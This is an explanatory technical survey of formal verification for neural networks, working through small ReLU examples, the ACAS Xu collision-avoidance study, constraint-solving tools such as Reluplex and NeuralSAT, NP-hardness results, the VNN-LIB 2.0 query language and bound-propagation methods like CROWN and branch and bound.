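# Formal verification of AI systems: symbolic methods, probabilistic model checking and the limits of black-box verification

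## What it means to verify a learned system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise requirement. It needs a model M, a mathematical description of the system, and a specification φ, a mathematical statement of the required behaviour. An algorithm called a verifier then checks whether M satisfies φ. Engineers have applied formal verification to circuits, device drivers and operating systems for decades. Over roughly the past ten years, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer.

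The verifier can return a proof that φ holds, a counterexample (an input or a run of the system that violates φ), or "unknown", which means that it ran out of time or its method was too coarse to decide. For neural networks, *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) expresses the specification as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Verification is difficult because the output f(x) must satisfy the postcondition for every input x that satisfies the precondition.

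### Testing and proof on a three-neuron network

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the total. Training sets the weights and biases. Much of the verification literature deals with ReLU networks, whose activation function, max(0, z), leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs that leave the same neurons at zero, the output is a linear function of the input, so the whole network computes a piecewise linear function.

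*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third is always x₂, so the output is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is the larger of the two inputs. This argument is a proof that covers every pair of real numbers.

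The second network has less obliging weights:

- h₁ = max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
- output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes, and lists a few outputs, such as 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). It seems to compute an approximate maximum of the two inputs. Suppose an engineer wants the network to satisfy a property φ, that for all x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 10, the output lies within 0.1 of the larger input. Both of Bollig's inputs satisfy φ, but (10, 0) violates it, because the three neurons give 3.3, 0 and 10.3 and the output is 10.853. This counterexample proves that the network does not satisfy φ, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

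Testing might have missed the violation. The violating inputs form a thin wedge along one edge of the square, where x₂ is so small relative to x₁ that h₂ stays at zero. The wedge covers about 3.8 per cent of the area, so there is about a 46 per cent chance that twenty inputs drawn at random would all fall outside it. A longer test run would very probably find this wedge, but no finite number of passed tests can rule out a thinner one, because the square contains infinitely many points.

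A proof has to cover whole regions at once. If the engineer narrows the precondition so that x₂ lies between 1 and 10, h₂ is always positive, and two cases remain. Where x₁ is at most x₂, the error is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂. Where x₁ is larger, it is 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂. Both expressions stay between −0.006 and 0.07 throughout the region, so the network satisfies the narrower specification.

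### Soundness, completeness and access

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A program that tries twenty random inputs and reports "proved" when all of them pass is unsound, as the wedge shows. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves a true property or finds a violation. Splitting the inputs into cases according to which neurons output zero gives a complete method for small ReLU networks, but three neurons allow up to 8 combinations and 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a trade-off between complete methods, which take exponential time in the worst case, and incomplete ones, which scale to larger networks but are sometimes inconclusive.

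Incomplete methods usually over-approximate, meaning that they compute a set containing every behaviour of the system and possibly others. On the narrower region, h₁ lies between 0.2 and 5.3, h₂ between 0.13 and 11.3, and h₃ between 0 and 9.27. Combining these extremes puts the output between 0.23 and 19.83, but the true maximum is about 10.04. The upper bound is loose because h₂ peaks when x₂ is 10 and h₃ peaks when x₂ is 1, so no input maximises both. From these bounds a verifier can soundly prove that the output never exceeds 20. It must return "unknown" when checking whether the output ever exceeds 11, although the true answer is no.

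Soundness in this sense is a property of an algorithm, and the programs that implement sound algorithms contain bugs. Because of this risk, the field's annual contest penalises wrong answers heavily. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reports a violation and run the network on it. This catches a false proof only if some competitor finds a valid counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the tool Marabou claimed proofs for every instance of one benchmark. No participant could refute any of them, but the claims later turned out to be unsound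 because of issues with an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues responded by training 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods do not find. Any verifier that reports a proof on one of these instances is wrong. The tests exposed bugs in three established tools, Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The last two went on to take the first two places in the 2025 competition. Anyone relying on a verifier's proof is therefore trusting its code as well as its mathematics, unless the tool also produces a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check.

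What a verifier can do also depends on its access to the system. White-box access includes the system's weights and structure, while black-box access is limited to its outputs on chosen inputs. "Black box" is also used more loosely for a system whose inner workings nobody understands, and a network can be a black box in that sense even when all its weights are available. The case analysis above needed the weights because they show exactly where h₂ drops to zero. A verifier limited to queries would know the outputs at the queried points but nothing certain about the points between them.

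Queries do amount to a proof when the possible inputs are few enough to test them all. If the second network only ever received whole numbers from 0 to 10, 121 runs would decide φ. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, round the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to a grid before the network receives them. Their method then only has to run the network, whatever its size or architecture. The resulting safety proof holds for the system with the rounding step and does not automatically apply to the original. The approach becomes impractical when there are many possible inputs. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 values.

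### From written programs to trained networks

The methods come from work on programs that people wrote. In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to attach logical assertions to a program and derive what must hold after each step from what held before it. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", to describe how a program behaves as it runs. A few years later Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently developed model checking, an automatic procedure that explores every reachable state of a finite model.

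A well-known product of this tradition is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system on which everything else depends. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* dates the completion of seL4's main correctness proof to 2009. According to the seL4 project, the C code in all verified configurations behaves precisely as the specification describes "and nothing more", and in some configurations a further proof extends to the machine code. These proofs rest on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* identifies as the place where faults can still occur. Trustworthy Systems also warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

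The seL4 proof relied on a specification and a program with an intelligible structure. A trained network often has neither. Anyone with white-box access can read its weights, and the arithmetic is simple, but the weights do not divide into parts with stated purposes. In a conventional program, a programmer can say what each function is for, so a verifier can prove each one against its own specification and then combine the results. The purpose of a neuron such as h₂ is not known in advance. In a network of three neurons, a little algebra recovers a rough answer (h₂ mostly carries x₂, and h₃ adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂), but there is no comparable shortcut for a network with millions of weights.

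The lack of a specification is the deeper problem. A camera system in a car has to recognise pedestrians, but no formula over pixel values defines a pedestrian. Bollig makes the same point about dogs, adding that if we could write down such a definition, we would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore verify properties they can write down. Robustness requires that small changes to a given image do not change its classification. Fairness requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, receive the same decision. Both properties are useful but fall well short of correctness, since even a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust.

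Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, include these difficulties in a wider list of five challenges. Their running example is an automatic emergency braking system, in which a network finds obstacles in camera images and a controller applies the brakes. Verifying such a system requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove, and learning complicates all three.

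- **Environment.** A device driver meets the outside world through a well-defined interface. On a road, designers may not know how many other agents are present or which variables matter. The traditional remedy is an over-approximate environment that permits more behaviour than can really occur. In traffic this yields too many spurious violations, since a car surrounded by drivers who might do anything can always crash. Probabilities would narrow the range, but those learned from data are only estimates, and the verifier has to take their uncertainty into account.
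- **Specification.** Besides the missing definition of a pedestrian, machine learning tends to state its goals as quantities to maximise, where formal methods expect a property that is true or false. Often the only statement of correct behaviour is a set of labelled examples, which is silent about every other input.
- **Modelling the learned part.** The authors cite networks with up to 60 million parameters, a figure that current systems exceed many times over. Some systems also go on learning in use, so that a proof about last month's weights need not apply to today's.
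- **Scalable computation.** Verification of large systems normally proceeds part by part, and this requires a specification for each part. A perception network may have none, so the specification problem returns here as a computational one.
- **Design.** Ideally engineers would build systems that are correct by construction. The authors find no general theory for doing this with learned components, even for a question as basic as when two perception networks, each of which meets its own specification, are more reliable together.

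One proposal for easing the specification problem is to start from the behaviour of the whole system. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object" can be written as a formula, even though "pedestrian" cannot. The proof must then cover the brakes, the road and the other traffic as well as the network.

### The network, its environment and its outputs

A proof may cover the network alone (open-loop verification) or the network together with the environment it acts on (closed-loop verification). An adaptive cruise control benchmark in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, illustrates the closed-loop case. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the acceleration of a car that follows another. The leading car suddenly brakes, and for the next 5 seconds the gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the following car. At a speed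 of 30 the required gap is 52, and the initial gap is between 79 and 100. The network acts every 0.1 seconds, so the property covers about fifty successive decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Whether the property holds therefore depends on the equations of motion as much as on the network's weights.

Even if a network behaves well on its own, the control loop that contains it may not. ACAS Xu, the system Bak and Tran studied, tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another. Its designers computed a very large table of advice from a Markov decision process (a model with states, actions and transition probabilities), and researchers compressed the table by a factor of 1000 into 45 small ReLU networks. A much-studied open-loop property requires the network to command a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. But an aircraft needs time to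 turn, and the advice may change a second later. Bak and Tran therefore modelled the flight as well. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed the advice instantly and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, yet they still found encounters in which the original networks failed to prevent a collision. This shows that verifying open-loop properties is not enough to establish collision avoidance, though the result concerns an early prototype and may not apply to later versions of the system.

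The third possible object of proof is a single output. If a network proposes that 8,051 = 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it. A theorem or program that comes with a machine-readable proof can be checked in the same way. As the seL4 project puts it, humans are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them, and checking is just as easy when a network created the proof. Black-box access is enough, because the checker doesn't need to know how the network produced the output or how large the network is. But the check gives no assurance about the next output, and it needs a specification of what a correct output is. That specification is easy to supply for an arithmetical claim, but for an action in the physical world it requires a world model, a formal model of the environment from which the action's consequences follow. The check can be no more accurate than that model.

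## Exact proofs about neural networks by constraint solving

Constraint solving expresses the search for a counterexample as a set of equations and inequalities. The verifier writes one equation for each neuron, then adds the precondition on the inputs and the negation of the property to be proved. If the solver returns "satisfiable", the set has a solution, and that solution is a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no solution exists and the property holds for every permitted input.

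### A proof by four linear programmes

Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. The constraints are the three equations, the bounds on the inputs, and y > 2.5.

Everything here is linear except the two max functions. Each neuron is either on, when its total is at least zero and it outputs that total, or off, when its total is at most zero and it outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes the state of both neurons, it can find the largest possible y by linear programming, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. In a bounded region the maximum always occurs at a corner. The diagonals of the input square cut it into four triangles, one for each on/off pattern.

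| h₁ | h₂ | Corners of the region | y in the region | y at the corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2x₁ | 0, 2, 2 |
| on | off | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | 0, 2, 0 |
| off | on | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x₁ − x₂ | 0, 2, 0 |
| off | off | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The true maximum of y is 2, so y > 2.5 has no solution in any of the four regions, which proves the property. If the property had been y ≤ 1.5, the first linear programme would have produced a counterexample such as (1, 0), where y = 2.

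Each linear programme is quick to solve, but the number of patterns doubles with every neuron. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reported that dedicated tools at the time could handle only very small networks, such as a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Progress since then has come largely from ways to avoid examining most of the patterns.

### Reluplex: split only when forced

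Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and repairs the values that lie outside their bounds. Each repair may push another variable out of bounds, so the process continues until every value is within its bounds or no repair is possible. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its total input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the pair to break the ReLU rule. It repairs out-of-bounds values first and then the pairs that break the rule. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same pair five times.

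Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two ReLU neurons, which receive x and −x. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output equals the input. They ask whether some input in that range gives an output of at least 0.5.

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so the first neuron's output also rises to 0.5.
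3. That neuron's total is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the algorithm raises the total to 0.5.
4. The total equals the network's input, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's total becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

Every constraint now holds, and the algorithm has found an answer without splitting on either neuron.

When splits are necessary, Reluplex limits their number by tightening the bounds on each variable as it goes. If a neuron's total can no longer fall below zero, the neuron must be on and needs no split. On the collision-avoidance networks described next, splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

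### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 early ACAS Xu networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

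The first test of Reluplex compared it with existing solvers on eight simple questions, all of which had solutions, with a limit of four hours per question. Two general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none of them. Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

The main study covered ten properties. The times below are totals over all the networks on which a run finished.

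| Property | Situation and required advice | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict at most 1500 | Proof for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 109.6 |
| φ2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | Counterexample for 35, proof for 1 | 23.0 |
| φ3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | Proof for 42 | 7.8 |
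| φ4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly: not clear of conflict | Proof for 42 | 3.5 |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proof for 1 | 5.4 |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | Proof for 1 | 50.1 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout for 1 | – |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | Counterexample for 1 | 11.1 |
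| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: strong left | Proof for 1 | 27.7 |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | Proof for 1 | 5.5 |

The short descriptions stand for exact inequalities. In φ3, for example, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying in almost the opposite direction to the aircraft. The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second, and the aircraft's is at least 980. The proof does not cover intruders outside these ranges, even one at 1,801 feet.

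The two properties that failed did so for different reasons. The 35 counterexamples to φ2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The counterexample to φ8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this disagreement, and retraining was expected to fix it.

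Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but their implementation used floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds to a fixed number of digits. Every 5,000 steps, the program measured the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this procedure increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

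### The mixed-integer encoding

Another approach hands the whole problem to a general optimiser. A mixed-integer linear programme is a linear programme in which some variables must take whole-number values. One such variable per neuron, restricted to 0 or 1, can record whether the neuron is on or off. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe a version that works as follows. Suppose that a neuron's total a always lies between −L and U. Its output h then satisfies

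- h − s = a
- 0 ≤ h ≤ U(1 − z)
- 0 ≤ s ≤ Lz

where z is 0 or 1 and s is an extra variable. If z = 0, then s must be 0, so h = a and the neuron is on. If z = 1, then h must be 0 and a = −s, which is at most zero, so the neuron is off.

A solver starts by letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme. In the example network, both totals lie between −2 and 2, so L = U = 2. The relaxed maximum of y is 3, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with both z's at 0.25. That is above 2.5, so the solver has to branch.

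With h₁ off, the relaxed maximum drops to 2, which settles two of the four patterns at once. With h₁ on, it is still 3, so the solver must also branch on h₂. Both resulting cases have a maximum of 2, so the proof ends with three cases instead of four. Larger networks offer many more chances to save work this way.

The savings depend on the bounds. With L = U = 100 the encoding is still exact, but the relaxed maximum is 101, so the solver must examine all four patterns unless it first tightens the bounds itself. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi an encoding with a single "very large" constant, which may partly explain its poor results in the comparison above. Sälzer and Lange point out that finite bounds are guaranteed to exist only when the precondition limits every input.

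Mixed-integer solving is still in use. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, applies it to smaller networks after computing tight bounds for each neuron, according to its entry in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The next section explains how tools compute such bounds.

### Learning from failed cases

SAT solvers, which are programs that solve purely logical puzzles, owe much of their speed to clause learning. When a combination of choices fails, the solver identifies the choices that caused the failure and records a rule (a clause) that forbids them. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Reluplex lost much of this benefit by handling ReLUs inside its arithmetic. Their tool, NeuralSAT, gives each neuron a true/false variable for whether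 it is on and uses a SAT-style search to choose the values. A separate arithmetic component checks whether the choices are compatible with the network and the negated property.

On the example network, the search might begin by assuming h₁ is off. Then y = h₂, which is at most 2, so y > 2.5 is impossible and the tool records the clause "h₁ is on". Assuming h₂ is off fails for the same reason and yields "h₂ is on". With both neurons on, y = 2x₁, which is also at most 2. No choices remain, so the constraints are unsatisfiable.

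Clauses save almost no work on two neurons. But suppose the search has fixed 40 neurons and finds that the contradiction comes from just two of them both being on. A clause that forbids this combination eliminates a quarter of all on/off patterns. NeuralSAT can also restart, discarding its current choices but keeping its clauses, so a bad early choice does not trap it. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together let the tool verify 53 per cent more problems on one challenging benchmark.

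Engineers often ask a series of related questions, for instance when looking for the largest neighbourhood in which a classification stays the same. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, carry clauses over from one question to the next. This is sound when the new question concerns the same network and both its input region and its set of forbidden outputs lie inside the old ones. In the example, "h₁ is on" remains valid if the input range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. It fails if the range grows to −2 to 2, because the input (2, −2) gives y = 4 while h₁ is zero. Reusing clauses made the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times faster.

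### Worst-case hardness

All these methods can still take exponential time, because deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A "yes" answer always has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, but a fast algorithm for deciding the answer would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them.

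The proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of three statements is true. Each statement is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues translate a formula into a network, with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with statements p, q and r becomes

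1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses. For a formula with n clauses, the output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies them all, so a verifier that answers this question also solves 3-SAT.

This works only if the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, and linear constraints cannot directly impose that. If every input is ½, then every clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as satisfied, even when the formula is contradictory. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with an extra piece of network that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that only values of x near 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange showed that this is wrong. At x = 2ε the expression is 0, which passes, and the same is true at ½. Their replacement is

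max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

They also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that a "yes" answer has short evidence. Katz and colleagues had proposed the satisfying input itself as evidence, without showing that it could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern instead, since a linear programme can check a given pattern in polynomial time. The problem is therefore easy whenever the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. Restricting the network in other ways doesn't help much. The problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, or when all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

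So unless P = NP, no exact verifier can be fast on every network and property. The theorem also suggests that a proof of safety can be much longer than a refutation, because a false property always has a short counterexample but a true one may have no comparably short proof.

This does not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify, because the networks in the reduction encode logical formulas, and training does not normally produce such networks. The 41 proofs of φ1 took about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, but φ7 timed out on a single network of the same size. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a tool's record on one set of problems is weak evidence about its speed on another.

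### What properties can say, and VNN-LIB 2.0

Each ACAS Xu property requires a certain output throughout a certain region of inputs. Local robustness is a special case. A network is δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every input whose coordinates all lie within δ of those of x. The verifier searches for an input in this range that gets a different label from x.

Katz and colleagues tested this at five points on one ACAS Xu network. At the first point, Reluplex found a change of label within δ = 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025, so the true limit lies between the two. At the fifth point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input.

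Other properties compare two runs. Monotonicity requires that raising a given input never lowers the output. To check it, the verifier encodes the network twice with separate variables and searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. The example network is monotone in x₁ but not in x₂, because raising x₂ from −1 to 0 while x₁ stays at 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. Global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs, wherever they lie, to give similar outputs, also uses two copies. An equivalence check encodes two different networks, such as an original and a compressed version, and searches for an input on which their outputs differ by more than a stated amount. Adding a second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

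Tools need a common language for such questions, and most of them use VNN-LIB. The network itself comes in a separate file, in a standard format called ONNX. Apart from a line giving the version number, the question about the example network looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
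(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line is the negated property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 had no formal grammar and that tools accepted incompatible variants of it. Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input array and one output array, so anyone checking monotonicity or equivalence had to merge the copies into one artificial network. The solver then could not share deductions between copies, and it verified a different file from the one that would be deployed.

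Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, and the user can declare that two of them are identical or share a structure but have different weights. It also gives access to neurons inside the network. Roy and colleagues define the exact mathematical meaning of each query and have formalised the standard in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version in the new language.

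The word "real" in the example addresses the rounding problem that Reluplex left open. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, but many solvers treat the arithmetic as exact. A user who writes "real" in a query explicitly permits this and accepts that the result may be unsound for the network as deployed. A user who wants a guarantee about the deployed arithmetic writes a type such as "float32" instead.

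Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the example network, y ≤ 2 is true, but a checker that tolerates inputs up to 0.0001 outside the square would accept x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, because they give y = 2.0002. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases remain, because the reference run that decides them also uses floating-point arithmetic.

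## Bounding a network's outputs, and what current tools can prove

Bound propagation bounds the values a network can produce, one layer at a time. The verifier starts from the permitted inputs, computes a set that contains every possible value of the first layer, uses that set to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. If the final set lies within the outputs the specification allows, the property holds; otherwise the verifier returns "unknown".

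The two-neuron network of the previous section shows how much the choice of set matters. It computes y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Each input lies between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y is 2, and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

### Intervals, zonotopes and star sets

Intervals are the sets that take the least computation. Both neurons' totals lie between −2 and 2, so both outputs lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Computing these bounds takes little more work than running the network twice, but they don't prove the property. As in the earlier three-neuron example, no input maximises both neurons at once. Intervals lose the information that the neurons share an input, and in a deep network such losses accumulate from layer to layer.

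A zonotope keeps part of that record. It expresses every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. Weighted sums preserve this form exactly, but a ReLU does not, so the verifier encloses the ReLU in a band. For a total z between −2 and 2, the output always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. The verifier writes it as z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is a new variable between −1 and 1. Adding the two neurons gives

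y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2.

The x₂ terms cancel, leaving y between −1 and 3. The upper bound has improved, but the lower bound is worse than the 0 from intervals because the band includes negative outputs that no ReLU can produce.

Star sets can describe more general shapes than zonotopes. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set as all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Pα ≤ q. A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. The extra inequalities let a star set describe one on/off pattern exactly. If both neurons are on, for instance, the coefficients satisfy α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0, and y = 2α₁. An exact analysis of the example produces four such stars, one for each pattern. The tool NNV can also keep a single, approximate star, which gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 here. Finding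 the extremes of a star requires solving a linear programme, which takes more computation than finding those of a zonotope.

### The triangle relaxation

The approximate star encloses each ReLU in a triangle. Suppose that a neuron's total z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off, so the verifier can treat it as linear and loses nothing. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners, which the following inequalities describe:

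- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last one is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). With l = −2 and u = 2, it becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows up to −lu/(u − l), which is 1 in the example. Narrowing the range of z to between −1 and 1 would reduce this error to ½. Tools therefore spend much of their time tightening the bounds on neurons deep inside the network.

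### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

Solving a linear programme with a triangle for every neuron is slow on large networks. DeepPoly and CROWN avoid this by bounding each neuron's output with one line above and one below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is h = αz, which is a valid bound for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards until only inputs remain:

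y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

To compute an upper bound, the method uses the upper line for a neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for one with a negative coefficient. It substitutes the extreme values of the inputs only at the end, after x₂ has cancelled. The whole calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform quickly.

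The lower slope α can take any value from 0 to 1, and the best value depends on the region. With the same α for both neurons, the example gives y ≥ 2αx₁. Over the whole square, α = 0 is best and gives y ≥ 0, while α = 1 gives only y ≥ −2. On the strip where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, α = 1 gives y ≥ 1, which is the exact minimum, while α = 0 still gives y ≥ 0. α,β-CROWN tunes a separate slope for each unstable neuron by gradient ascent. Because every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, stopping the tuning early can make the bound looser but not unsound.

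### Branch and bound

No slope brings the example's upper bound below 3, so the verifier has to split the problem. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. For each case, the verifier computes a margin, a lower bound on by how much the property holds. A positive margin proves the case. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the case into one where the neuron is on and one where it is off, and puts both in a queue. The proof is complete when the queue is empty.

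| Case | Upper bound on y | Margin (2.5 minus the bound) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neuron fixed | 3 | −0.5 | Split on h₁ |
| h₁ off | 2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| h₁ on | 3 | −0.5 | Split on h₂ |
| h₁ on, h₂ on | 2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | 2 | 0.5 | Proved |

These are the same cases that the mixed-integer solver examined, but each bound now comes from substitution instead of a linear programme. A GPU can process a large batch of cases at once.

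Fixing a neuron's state also restricts the inputs, and the verifier loses precision if it ignores that restriction. With both neurons on, y = 2x₁, which could be as low as −2 somewhere in the square. But in this case x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ must both be at least zero. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that carry this information. For any β₁ and β₂ that are at least zero,

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂),

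because the right-hand side only subtracts quantities that cannot be negative in this case. With both multipliers at 1, the right-hand side is 0, so the verifier recovers the true minimum. It tunes the multipliers by gradient ascent along with the slopes, and again any permitted values are sound.

A split usually improves the margin, but not always, because the verifier chooses new slopes for each case. Ren and colleagues recorded α,β-CROWN's searches on five networks. On four of them, the margin never fell along at least 97 per cent of the paths through the search tree, and on the fifth, it never fell along 72.3 per cent. Their tool uses this pattern by fixing several neurons at once and then searching backwards for the point where the margin turns positive. On 500 problems, it cut the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent, depending on the network.

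The verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₂ into four equal strips reduces the upper bound on y to 2.3 in the two inner strips and 2.4 in the two outer ones, which proves the property without fixing a neuron. Splitting works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels that can all vary independently.

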